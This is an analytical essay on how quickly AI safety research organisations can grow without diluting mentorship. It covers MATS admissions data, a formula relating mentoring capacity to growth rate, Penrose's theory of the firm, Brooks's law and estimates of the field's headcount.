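# How fast AI safety research organisations can grow while keeping mentorship quality

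## Why supervision limits the growth of research teams

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or aims their developers never intended. Many people want to enter this young field and donors have a great deal of money for it, yet its organisations hire few beginners. One common explanation is that beginners need supervision from experienced researchers, and there are too few of them to provide it. If that is right, an organisation that hires faster than it can supervise will add staff without producing much more good research.

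About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a large training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS had grown roughly twentyfold in three years. Across all such programmes, the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a personal project that reads organisations' public job feeds, found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, of which 6%, or about four, suited someone early in a career. The gap between trainees and openings is wide even allowing for the limits of this count, which covers one day and eight employers, leaves out the largest AI companies, and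 misses jobs that are not publicly advertised.

Funding is plentiful overall, though not for every team. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expected his organisation to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main donor. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations able to put another $10 million to good use, so a shortage of funds may still hold back particular teams. Muehlhauser also said that his organisation can hire only so many early-career staff to assess grants before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. Research organisations describe much the same limit, as did people MATS interviewed in late 2025, although some large employers were limited by headcount rules instead.

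### Employers and fellowships

Four kinds of employer do most AI safety research. Companies that build AI, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR work outside those companies. Governments run institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. Universities employ professors who supervise safety research and train students as part of their job, with several years to train each doctoral student. Some for-profit start-ups also specialise in safety. An experienced researcher in any of these places may be running their own projects while teaching other people to run theirs.

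A fellowship is a fixed-term training programme, usually lasting a few months, that gives a junior researcher a mentor and a project. A junior researcher here is someone who cannot yet choose and run good research projects without regular guidance, even if they have years of experience in another line of work. MATS, a nonprofit, is the fellowship with the most public data. Since late 2021 it has supported over 500 researchers, whose mentors mostly work at the kinds of organisation just listed. In its January 2026 guide for applicants, MATS described a 12-week programme in Berkeley, London or online. Fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at the end. The autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, and was part of MATS's move to three cohorts a year.

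Most MATS fellows train for longer than the programme's headline length. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS put the share who continue at about 75% in January 2026 and at over 80% in its autumn notice. A fellow who stays on gets roughly nine to fifteen months of research with a mentor available, which is still much less than a doctorate provides.

### Three jobs called supervision

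Supervision covers several kinds of work, some scarcer than others. In *Evaluating and supporting leadership, management, and mentoring*, McIntosh and Antes (2025) distinguish three roles in a scientific team. A research leader sets the vision and strategy and finds the resources. A research manager oversees daily operations so that the work gets done reliably. A research mentor helps individuals learn research skills, grow and build careers. The framework is conceptual and draws on the literature on workplaces and laboratories. They stress that the roles overlap and that one person often holds all three.

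Applied to a single junior's project, the division looks like this:

- **Scientific direction** means deciding which question to ask, what evidence would answer it, and when to stop.
- **Project management** means planning the work, checking progress and clearing obstacles such as a missing dataset or a stalled request for computing time.
- **Personal and career development** means helping the junior to gain skills and confidence and to find the next job.

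AI safety organisations tend to use "mentor" more broadly than McIntosh and Antes do, to mean an experienced researcher who mainly directs juniors' scientific work and teaches them through it.

Scientific direction needs an expert in the field, because the decisions depend on knowing what other people have tried and which results tend to fail under scrutiny. Project management needs much less expertise in the field. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which reports a conversation with MATS co-lead Ryan Kidd, lists the requirements as some familiarity with safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience. Former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. In an advert for a Senior Research Manager, MATS similarly asks for three years of management experience and two in a technical industry. Both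 pieces of evidence come from MATS, but it has many cohorts' experience of this arrangement, in which every fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor.

A good coach can help with parts of career development, such as managing time or recovering from a bad month. But only someone who has read a junior researcher's experiments and can judge their research questions can tell them that the experiments are sound and the choice of questions is weak.

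McIntosh and Antes point out that science has long promoted technically able people into leading and managing, which call for other skills. Handing project management to someone else may therefore improve it as well as save the expert's time. But no organisation can easily hand over scientific direction, because of how people learn to provide it.

### Why research taste is slow to learn

Researchers use the phrase "research taste" for the ability to pick promising questions, scope projects sensibly and drop failing ones without guidance. It is hard to acquire because people learn from feedback, and feedback on this skill is rare.

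Researchers get feedback on their choice of projects more slowly than programmers get feedback on their code. A programmer usually discovers a mistake within minutes, through an error message or an absurd number, and a beginner may correct dozens in a day. A small experiment may produce a result in hours or days, but Chris Olah observes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that a real test of an idea often takes months, which leaves a researcher with only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. At three or four a year, someone would finish a four-year doctorate with twelve to sixteen pieces of feedback on their own choices, some of them distorted by bad luck or poor execution.

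A junior can learn which research ideas are good faster from a mentor than from finishing projects. Olah suggests that the junior list research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and then discuss the ones on which they disagree. Twenty ideas might take an hour. The ratings draw on the mentor's past failures. They are noisier than the results of twenty finished projects, but no junior will finish that many this year.

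Some researchers doubt that juniors should rely on a mentor's judgement. In one of the replies that Olah collected, Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his research errors came from heeding the criticism of mentors he respected, and that nearly everyone had at first dismissed his best work. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we don't hear from the people who ignored advice and were wrong. He also suspected that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start. These are informed opinions, and Olah calls his own piece a rough note. Still, Szegedy's complaint identifies a real drawback of learning from a mentor's ratings. The junior learns to predict the mentor, which is useful only to the extent that the mentor has good taste.

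That judgement comes up in an ordinary week's work. Suppose a junior researcher wants to know whether a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. On Monday an AI coding agent writes the software. It crashes, and the error message shows where the fault is within a minute. By Tuesday evening the probe separates lies from honest answers with 95% accuracy, and the researcher plans to spend the next month repeating the result on five more models.

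On Wednesday the junior meets the mentor, who asks to see some of the prompts before looking at the accuracy figure. Every lie in the dataset came from a prompt that told the model to lie, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. The mentor suggests testing the probe on prompts that contain the same instruction but that the model answers truthfully. On Thursday the junior runs the test, and accuracy falls to 58%, not far above chance.

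The junior researcher could now build a better dataset, ask a narrower question or abandon the project, and Thursday's results don't show which is best. The mentor has seen two similar projects get stuck on building datasets. On Friday they agree to spend two weeks on a new dataset and decide what result would make them stop. Meanwhile, a research manager has noticed that the junior researcher's computing allowance is about to expire and has renewed it.

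The mentor spent perhaps ninety minutes on all this and probably saved a month. That time was useful only because the mentor knew the project well enough to ask for the prompts first. Keeping that much of a project in mind also takes work, which a mentor must repeat for every additional junior.

### The apprenticeship argument

In December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, answered questions from the public. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who was then one of the fund's managers, wrote that new research fields are particularly hard to grow quickly, because the only successful ways he had seen of teaching research resemble apprenticeship: doctorates, residency programmes, or work in a team of more experienced researchers. Each takes up an expert's time. Assistants and advice from peers can help an expert teach more people, but he doubted that they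 would more than double the growth rate.

Technology start-ups can multiply their staff in a year because, Gleave argued, they hire people whom universities and earlier employers have already taught to program. He thought most organisations that scaled up successfully had drawn on existing talent. An AI safety organisation could try the same with researchers from nearby fields, but Gleave warned that researchers tend to follow their own interests and can be surprisingly hard to move to a new subject.

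A longer queue of applicants therefore lets an organisation choose better people but need not produce more hires, because the number it can absorb depends on its mentors. Gleave guessed that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year with adequate mentorship. Asya Bergal, a fellow manager of the fund, agreed in the same discussion that a lack of mentorship and organisational capacity kept organisations from taking on more inexperienced people. She knew of no good remedy except funding very capable people to start organisations and become mentors. But she thought existing organisations understood the problem, and she expected it to ease a good deal with time.

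Gleave called his view of research fields a "hot take" and based it on what he had seen, without comparing training methods. Later writers mostly agree with him. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concluded in 2026 that the field was short of senior researchers who could mentor juniors. But that review and the advice from 80,000 Hours both rely heavily on MATS and Kidd, so his view has less independent support than it seems.

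The argument also covers only work that needs research taste. Another participant in the 2020 discussion objected that donors could back more scalable organisations, such as a large engineering team that manages data on biological risks. That seems right, and the point also applies within a research organisation. A trained engineer needs only modest supervision to do work that a senior researcher has already specified closely, so the limit applies to juniors who are there to learn how to choose the work.

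### The founders had no mentors

In the same exchange, Gleave said that he was hesitant about large numbers of people working independently for long, because organisations provide structure and mentorship. Linda Linsefors, who was helping independent researchers to organise, objected that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders ever did.

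Gleave's claim was about learning to do research of any kind. Linsefors's objection would refute the narrower claim that nobody can learn safety research without a safety mentor, but whether it counts against Gleave depends on how the founders learned to do research, which Linsefors did not say. Someone who took a doctorate in computer science or physics before turning to AI safety has served an apprenticeship in research, though not in AI safety. A founder who was entirely self-taught would count against Gleave's claim, while one who spent five years in somebody's laboratory would be closer to the trained programmer whom a start-up hires.

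The founders are also a biased sample. They are visible because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who started alone in the same years and failed. The founders' success shows that some people can manage without a mentor in the field, but it is weak evidence of what share of juniors could or how long it would take them, both of which an employer has to estimate.

Some later founders had support. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research and is a former MATS fellow, has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The remark appears in a MATS recruitment notice, which is unlikely to include doubts about the programme. It is still decent evidence that such programmes help people found organisations, but it is weak evidence that the mentoring made the difference, because a fellowship also supplies colleagues and contacts.

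Linsefors's objection weakens the argument somewhat, because some people need very little teaching, and an organisation that can recognise them can grow faster than its supply of mentors would otherwise allow. But most of the juniors in the queue will probably need some of a mentor's time each week.

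## Calculating how many juniors a team can train

A team can take on as many juniors as its mentors have hours for. A team lead can estimate those hours from a few weeks of the mentors' calendars. By also guessing how long training takes and how many juniors stay afterwards, the lead can estimate how fast the team can grow without reducing each junior's supervision.

### From weekly hours to mentoring capacity

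The first step is to count the researchers who can mentor now, meaning those who have good research taste and are willing to teach. Job titles are a poor guide. An excellent researcher who moved from another field last month may not belong in the count.

The next step is to estimate how many hours each mentor has for mentoring in an ordinary week, after their own research, hiring and management. Past calendars are more reliable than intentions, since most people plan for a quieter week than they get.

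The number of hours a junior needs is harder to pin down. In the example of the lie-detecting probe, the mentor spent about ninety minutes in one week on a single project. Reading code and drafts and answering questions between meetings could easily double that. Mentoring capacity, written m, is the number of juniors one mentor can train at once before the quality of supervision falls, so:

m = weekly hours a mentor has for mentoring ÷ weekly hours a junior needs

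If a team has six mentors with six hours a week each for mentoring, and each junior needs three hours a week, then m is 2. The team can train 12 juniors, for a total of 18 researchers. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples below.

Adding up all the mentors' hours can overstate how many juniors a team can train. If the six mentors had five hours each, their 30 hours would be enough for ten juniors at three hours each. But each mentor could fully supervise only one junior, with two hours left over, so the team could train only six unless pairs of mentors shared some juniors.

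Juniors' needs also change over time. A junior might need five hours of mentoring a week in the first year and a little over two in each of the next three, which still averages three. A team whose juniors are mostly new will therefore need more than three hours a week per junior.

### From capacity to a growth rate

Mentoring capacity limits the size of the team today. How fast the team can grow depends on how quickly juniors turn into mentors, because each new mentor creates room for m more juniors. The calculation needs three more numbers:

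- T, the training time: the years a junior needs before being able to mentor others.
- p, the share of juniors who become mentors and stay.
- a, the share of mentors who leave each year.

Suppose training takes four years (T = 4), half of the juniors who finish become mentors and stay (p = 0.5), and 10% of mentors leave each year (a = 0.1). If the 12 juniors finish at a steady pace, three finish each year, which adds 1.5 mentors. The team loses 0.6 of its six existing mentors in the same year, so it gains 0.9 mentors overall, or 15%.

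The same steps work for any team. With M mentors there are mM juniors, of whom mM/T finish each year and pmM/T become mentors, while aM mentors leave. Dividing the net gain by M gives the sustainable growth rate, g:

g = pm/T − a

Total staff grows at this rate too, provided the team keeps m juniors for each mentor. After a year the example team has 6.9 mentors and room for 13.8 juniors (the fractions arise because these are averages). It can therefore recruit 4.8 juniors: three to replace those who finished and 1.8 to fill the new places. This assumes that juniors who don't become mentors leave. Any who stayed on as engineers would increase headcount but not mentoring capacity.

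An organisation can also hire mentors from outside. If h is the number it hires each year as a share of the mentors it already has, the formula becomes:

g = pm/T − a + h

Hiring one outside mentor a year into a team of six makes h about 0.17 and more than doubles the growth rate, from 15% to about 32%. The effect shrinks as the team grows, because one hire is then a smaller share of the mentors.

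The formula assumes that every mentor is always training as many juniors as they can, and that juniors finish at a steady rate. Neither is true of real teams. A team trains fewer juniors than the formula gives when a mentor is on parental leave or between projects, or when a training place stays empty for six months.

The steady flow matters more than it might seem. In a growing team, recent recruits outnumber people near the end of their training, so fewer than a quarter of the juniors will finish in a given year if each takes exactly four years. Let the team recruit R juniors a year now, with recruitment growing at rate g. The people finishing today started T years ago, when the intake was only Re^(−gT), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the intakes of the last T years gives R(1 − e^(−gT))/g juniors in training. The share finishing each year is therefore g/(e^(gT) − 1) instead of 1/T. Putting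 that share into the balance of mentors gives the condition:

(g + a)(e^(gT) − 1) = mpg

This equation has no simple solution for g, but a spreadsheet can find one quickly. For the example team, g is about 10%. Only 2.4 of the 12 juniors finish each year instead of 3, which cuts growth by a third. The table compares the two versions, changing one input at a time.

| Team | Growth if a share 1/T of juniors finish each year | Growth if every junior takes exactly T years |
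|---|---|---|
| Example team (m = 2, p = 0.5, T = 4, a = 0.1) | 15% | 10% |
| Mentoring capacity of 3 | 27.5% | 16.5% |
| Mentoring capacity of 4 | 40% | 21.5% |
| Training time of 3 years | 23% | 16% |
| 20% of mentors leave each year | 5% | 3% |
| One outside mentor a year for every six | 32% | 22% |

Training times vary between people, so the true figure will usually lie somewhere between the two columns. A cautious planner should use the right-hand one. (Its rates compound continuously, so 16.5% adds about 18% over a full year.)

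The result is very sensitive to the guess about hours. If juniors need four hours a week instead of three, m falls to 1.5 and the simple formula gives about 9%. If they need two, m is 3 and the formula gives 27.5%. Being wrong by an hour either way can move the result across most of Gleave's 10–30% range, so the formula's agreement with his guess only weakly supports either.

Luck also matters a good deal in small teams. If each of six mentors has a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, then two or more will leave in about one year in nine. Losing two would cut capacity from 12 juniors to eight when 12 are already in post. A team this small has good reason to leave a place or two empty, even though those places count as lost growth in the formula.

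### Doubling the team in a year

Suppose the same team receives a large grant and doubles from 18 people to 36 within a year, hiring only juniors. By the end of the year, three of the original juniors have finished, 1.5 of them have become mentors, and 0.6 of a mentor has left. The team then has 6.9 mentors and 29.1 juniors, or about 4.2 juniors per mentor instead of 2.

If mentors still give six hours a week, each junior gets about 85 minutes instead of three hours. To keep giving each junior three hours, a mentor would have to spend nearly 13 hours a week, about a third of a working week. About 20 of the 29 juniors are in their first year, and if they need more help than the others, even 13 hours is too few. At five hours for each first-year junior and a little over two for everyone else, a mentor would need nearly 18 hours.

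The overload lasts for years. If training takes four years, no new recruit can mentor until the fifth year after the expansion began. Even if the team stopped hiring, it would have 2.7 juniors per mentor two years after the doubling and 2.2 after three.

Putting m = 4.2 into the growth formula gives growth of over 40% a year, but only if supervision stays good enough to keep p and T where they were. If less supervision per junior cuts the share who become mentors from 0.5 to 0.3 and lengthens training from four years to five, the formula gives about 15%, the same as before the expansion. The organisation would be paying twice as many juniors and supervising them badly, without producing new mentors any faster relative to the number it already has.

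Doubling can still make sense if the new people are trained engineers, who need little mentoring, or if they arrive as a group with its own mentors.

### How much better use of mentors' time can add

In the Long-Term Future Fund discussion, Gleave said that better use of experts' time would at most double the growth rate. He gave no calculation, but we can use the formula to work out what would have to be true for him to be right.

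Doubling mentoring capacity more than doubles growth. Raising m from 2 to 4 lifts the example team's growth from 15% to 40% in the simple version, because twice as many juniors become mentors while the same share of mentors leaves. If every junior takes exactly four years, growth rises from about 10% to 21.5%, just over double. Exactly doubling growth would require an m of about 3.2 in the simple version, or about 3.8 in the four-year version.

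Gleave's ceiling is therefore a guess about m, that no arrangement will let a mentor who now trains two juniors train many more than three or four. The arithmetic also allows five, so any limit would come from how much work is left for the mentor after research managers take over the rest.

The "twofold" framing is also misleading for teams that barely grow. Suppose juniors who become mentors add 15% to a team's mentors each year, while 10% of mentors leave, so the team grows at 5%. Raising m by a third increases the 15% to 20%, which doubles growth to 10%. If 15% of mentors left each year instead, growth would start at zero, and no multiple could describe the improvement. Comparing the options in percentage points is safer.

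Raising m also produces a one-time burst of hiring that is easy to mistake for a higher growth rate. When the example team raises m from 2 to 3, it can take on six more juniors immediately, which increases its size by a third, from 18 to 24. Growth then drops back to about 10% a year. If training takes exactly four years, the number of people becoming mentors stays the same for the next four years, since they all come from earlier intakes. Growth begins to climb, unevenly, towards 16.5% only when the extra juniors start to finish their training.

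Even that lasting gain depends on the extra juniors becoming mentors. If they leave after a one-year project, the team gets a one-time increase in size but no further growth from them. A manager whose team grew by a third last year through better use of mentors' time has learned very little about how fast it can grow next year.

### Penrose on the limits of managers' time

The economist Edith Penrose made a version of this argument about companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), where she argued that the time of existing managers limits how fast a company can expand. According to *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007), she saw a firm as a group of people with experience of working together. Managers need that experience to be effective, and newcomers can only get it inside the firm, with help from the managers already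 there. Because this takes time, a firm can expand only as fast as it can develop managers, however good its opportunities are.

Penrose's argument about managers is close to the reasoning behind the growth formula, which applies to mentors instead. Her argument also predicts that rapid growth in one period will slow growth in the next, which economists call the Penrose effect. After doubling in a year, the example team would likewise have to stop hiring for more than three years to get back to two juniors per mentor.

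Lockett and his co-authors looked for this pattern in Sweden. They took private enterprises that had at least 20 employees in November 1996, traced their staff numbers back to 1987, and analysed the 6,433 that had grown over the period. They separated growth through hiring from growth through buying other firms. Firms that had grown through hiring in earlier years grew less that way later, while acquisitions seemed to help later hiring. The sample leaves out firms that dissolved or failed to grow, so it is a poor guide to what happens when expansion goes badly.

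Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated a later version of the Swedish analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. These firms averaged about 13 employees, compared with 42 in Sweden, which makes them closer in size to an AI safety organisation. An extra ten percentage points of organic growth in one year was associated with about 4.4 points less in the next. Acquisitions also reduced hiring slightly at first, contrary to the Swedish result, but increased it two to four years after they were completed. The researchers suggest that firms need time to absorb what they have bought.

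Part of the 4.4 points may be a statistical artefact. The method compares each firm's growth with its own average over only about four years, so an unusually good year raises that average and makes the other years look worse. In the simplest version of such a regression, random growth would produce an apparent slowdown of about 2.5 points. The effect looked stronger in smaller firms, but the data covered fewer years for each of them, which could account for much of the difference.

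Neither study measured managers' time, and a firm may slow down for other reasons, such as having used up its easiest opportunities. Lockett and colleagues thought this was probably the greater difficulty for modern firms, and they cited the economist Paul Geroski's view that the costs of absorbing growth don't appear to be very high. Penrose drew her theory from manufacturers in the 1950s, when markets were expanding quickly, and assumed that opportunities were unlimited.

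*The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* tests the mechanism more directly than the first two studies. Japanese firms that sent more staff from Japan to their American operations were better able to keep growing from one period to the next, as were firms with more experience at home before they entered the market. We would expect this if experienced people were the scarce resource, and sending staff from Japan resembles adding h to the growth formula. But a company may also send more people to the operations it already expects to grow.

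Penrose's assumption about opportunities may suit AI safety better than it suits most modern companies, since applicants are plentiful and research questions don't seem to be running out. Her account of what newcomers must learn fits less well, because she had in mind knowledge of who can do what in a particular firm and how its people work together. Someone who learned research taste in one laboratory can use much of it in another, so an outside mentor should become useful sooner than Penrose's argument implies. They still need some time to learn the new team's projects, but the formula omits this by counting them as full mentors from the day they arrive.

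### Brooks's law and projects already under way

Penrose's theory concerns growth over years, while a better-known rule from software engineering concerns the first weeks after new people join. Fred Brooks, who had worked on IBM's Operating System/360, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

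His example is a job planned to take three people four months, or 12 person-months of work. The first quarter takes two months instead of one. If only that part was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months of work for five trained people to do in one month.

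On these numbers alone, the larger team would finish after about 4.4 months, sooner than the five months the original three would need. Brooks concluded that it would finish no sooner, because the manager must also divide the work again, losing some of what has been done, and allow more time for testing. His law therefore depends on more than the time spent on training. Brooks also argued that communication grows faster than staff. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from 18 to 36 would raise the number of pairs from 153 to 630.

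Later work has narrowed Brooks's law. In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, a chapter in the 1995 edition, Brooks described two models of it. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick's simulation of a medium-sized project found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always delay it further, and that adding them early was much safer. Stutzke's simpler model counted the time mentors lost to training newcomers. He checked it against a real project that had slipped midway, doubled its staff and still met its original deadline. Brooks still kept his law as a rule of thumb.

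McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, went further and argued that the law applies only in the last phase of a project, which managers often think they have reached when they are months away from it. He also called a month of training an absurdly conservative assumption for newcomers to a project only two months old. He argued from experience and offered no measurements of training time. He is probably right about ordinary programming, but learning a codebase is a much smaller task than learning which research questions are worth asking.

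Evidence on how team size affects productivity is mixed. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub with over 100,000 developers in total. Output per developer fell as teams grew, and changes in how people worked together could explain the fall. But *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes an analysis of projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output rose faster than team size, though this advantage began to fade above ten people. Gote and colleagues think poor samples and choices of measure explain many such disagreements. Both analyses measure how much code teams write, so they can't show whether a research team is pursuing a good question.

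In research, Brooks's law applies best to a shared project with a deadline. Adding two juniors to a three-person team a month before it submits a paper will rarely help it finish sooner, because someone has to explain the experiments, usually the person whose work is holding up the paper. A junior who starts a separate project causes much less disruption, since they coordinate mainly with their mentor. With two juniors per mentor, a team of 18 has 12 such relationships and a team of 36 has 24, so doubling the team doubles these relationships, while the number of possible pairs of people roughly quadruples. Mentors' hours still limit how many juniors the team can train, for the reason given in the growth formula.

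Brooks also recorded an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project could sustain staff growth of 30% a year. Vyssotsky thought faster growth would strain how people informally keep each other informed. His figure matches the top of Gleave's range, though he was worried about communication and Gleave about teaching. Brooks also cited Fernando Corbató of MIT, who warned that a long project should expect to lose 20% of its people each year. If the example team lost mentors at that rate, it could grow by at most 5% a year without hiring mentors from outside.

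## Setting a growth rate: advice and track record

The growth formula gives each team its own figure, but the inputs are guesses, so it makes sense to compare the result with advice from experienced people and the growth rates of similar teams. Most of the advice falls between 10% and 30% a year. Several well-known teams have reportedly grown faster, though some of those reports look less impressive when examined closely.

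### Gleave's range

Gleave gave his 10–30% figure in the Long-Term Future Fund's public question session of 4–7 December 2020. Someone had asked why nearly all of the fund's recent grants had gone to individuals. He replied that organisations could absorb newcomers only slowly, so the fund was giving talented people room to develop in the meantime. The figure was a personal judgement. He introduced it as a tangent and cited no organisation's growth record to support it.

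The range is also wide. A team of 20 would grow to 32 people after five years at 10% a year and to 74 at 30%, so a manager who adopts "10–30%" as a policy still has to choose a rate within it.

Gleave suggested that growth could exceed his estimate if juniors first took a doctorate in any area of AI where they could find good supervision, then joined a safety organisation. He thought this was probably the best way to absorb most of the extra juniors, although they would take three to five years to arrive. Anyone who followed the advice in 2021 would have finished between 2024 and 2026, so organisations may now have more trained candidates than when he made his estimate.

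Another participant accepted the range for most organisations but thought that a few could grow much faster and end up with most of the funding. Suppose ten organisations start with 20 people each. Nine grow at 20% a year and one doubles every year. After five years the nine have about 450 people in total and the tenth has 640. So Gleave could be right about most organisations even if most researchers worked at organisations that had not followed his advice. The same participant had built an organisation that worked well when small, and thought funding was so uncertain that founders had good reason to do this.

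Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, gave a similar figure in a company recruitment post in early 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He guessed that, for increases of up to 25%, adding staff would do about ten times as much good as increasing computing power by the same percentage, but that with larger increases, if they came quickly enough, an extra hire could leave the team worse off. Shah didn't specify a period, and his own team had been growing by more than 25% a year for two years, so the figure can't be taken as an annual limit.

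Vyssotsky's 30% for large software projects is close to both figures. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but each figure is one person's judgement, and only Gleave's is about mentorship.

### Whether hiring has caught up with supply

Gleave also expected that if organisations kept growing at 10–30% a year, they would eventually grow faster than the supply of people who wanted to do this work. His median guess was that this would happen in three to seven years, between December 2023 and December 2027.

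In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that fellowship applications were growing by 80% a year and mentor applications by 120%, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25%. At those rates, the number of fellowship applications per working researcher rises by 44% a year. Kidd warned that the post contained "a lot of hot takes" and that he had a stake in the subject, since part of his job is to expand the field.

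He gave lower figures two months later, in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Fellow applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, depending on the calculation, and mentor applications by about 1.5. The field was still growing by 25% a year, so applicants per researcher would rise by 12–36% a year. That is slower than before, but still in the opposite direction from Gleave's forecast. Kidd guessed that applications would keep growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

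Applications are a poor measure of talent, however. They rise when a programme advertises, which MATS had only recently begun to do, and when people apply again after a rejection. Their growth rate is also uncertain, because Transformer reported a twentyfold rise in three years, or about 2.7 times a year, which is well above any of Kidd's figures.

The number of places at MATS seems to have kept up with demand more recently. Kidd put its acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts offers at 5.7% of applications. MATS had changed its selection process, and an offer is not quite the same as an acceptance, so it is safer to say that the rate stopped falling than that it rose. But these are training places, not jobs. If the field had about 600 technical staff in 2025 and grew by 25% in a year, it would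 add about 150 jobs, on top of replacing leavers. A single MATS cohort could nearly fill those jobs, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year.

MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. It therefore isn't short of volunteers, which is evidence against the view that mentors are the main shortage. Mentors probably volunteer partly because guiding one fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than training an employee for several years. Some applicants may also have been too inexperienced to mentor.

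Gleave's prediction still has a year to run, but for it to come true, hiring would have to speed up a great deal or interest in the field would have to cool. So far he seems to have been wrong mainly about the number of people who want to join these organisations, which has grown much faster than he expected. The field has grown by 25% a year, which is within the range he gave for organisations. But that figure includes organisations that didn't exist in 2020, so we can't infer from it how fast a typical organisation grew.

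### New organisations or larger ones

The 25% figure comes from Stephen McAleese, as Kidd said in the podcast. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese listed 70 organisations that had done technical AI safety research, with the year each one started and an estimate of its full-time equivalent staff (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one). To estimate each organisation's staff, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. His total was 604 FTEs in 67 active organisations. Kidd had supplied some of the data, so their figures are not independent.

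McAleese then fitted curves to the number of organisations and FTEs from 2010 to 2025. Organisations grew by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%, so it looks as though the average organisation didn't get any bigger and the field grew by adding new ones.

That inference doesn't follow, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been the size it was in 2025, as he explained in the comments. His dataset has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2025, so he also counted 30 in 2010, the year the company started. The two curves therefore show only that newer organisations tended to be smaller in 2025 than older ones, and they would look the same if every older organisation had grown tenfold.

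The assumption also understates the whole field's growth rate, because it inflates headcounts in the early years. McAleese's model has about 50 technical FTEs in 2015, which he agreed was too high after a commenter guessed that there had been at most 30. Growth from 50 to 604 in ten years is 28% a year, while growth from 30 would be 35%. The earlier, 2022 version of his model started each organisation with one person and added staff steadily. He recalled in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that it gave 28% a year.

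We can still answer the question from his data if we use only the sizes he estimated at the time. Organisations that started in 2023 or later had 243 of the 604 FTEs in 2025, or 40%. New organisations therefore account for much of the recent growth, whatever happened to the older ones.

Thirteen of the older organisations appear in both his 2022 and 2025 estimates and were still active in 2025. Their combined technical staff rose from 152 to 195, or about 9% a year. That increase of 43 people is far smaller than the 243 who worked at the newer organisations.

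This comparison depends heavily on a few doubtful guesses. McAleese put the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, at 30 people in 2022 and 10 in 2025, but someone who works there estimated 18. Leaving that group out raises the growth rate to 15% a year. Apart Research grows from 4 people to 30, and leaving out only that group lowers the rate to 4%.

The most serious gap is at the largest companies, which may have grown fastest. McAleese acknowledged he might have underestimated Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He put Anthropic at 40, while Shah thought its safety team was probably much larger than Google DeepMind's. If the true figures were, for example, 40 for Google DeepMind and 80 for Anthropic, the thirteen organisations would have grown by about 17% a year.

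New organisations probably supplied most of the field's recent growth, while a typical older one grew slowly, at perhaps 5–20% a year, so the inference holds in a weaker form. That rate fits Gleave's range, but it doesn't show that mentorship determined it. Kidd wrote that grantmakers had held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately, because rapid expansion seemed risky. Some of the large employers that MATS interviewed had the capacity to grow but couldn't get permission to hire. If funders believe that 10–30% is the safe rate and award grants accordingly, organisations will grow at that rate whether or not the belief is true.

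### Growth at Google DeepMind

The best-documented case of fast growth is Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in 2024 up to October. Shah estimated that it then had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. These figures imply that it had 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and nearly doubled in under two years. He expected similar growth rates under other definitions of the team.

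We know more about whom the team wanted to hire in 2025 than about whom it had hired before. Shah wrote in the recruitment post that the team wanted engineers first, then a more even split between engineers and scientists later in the year. Engineers didn't need a doctorate, and neither did scientists who could show comparable research skill. The roles weren't aimed at complete beginners, but the team would also consider strong software engineers with only some background in machine learning.

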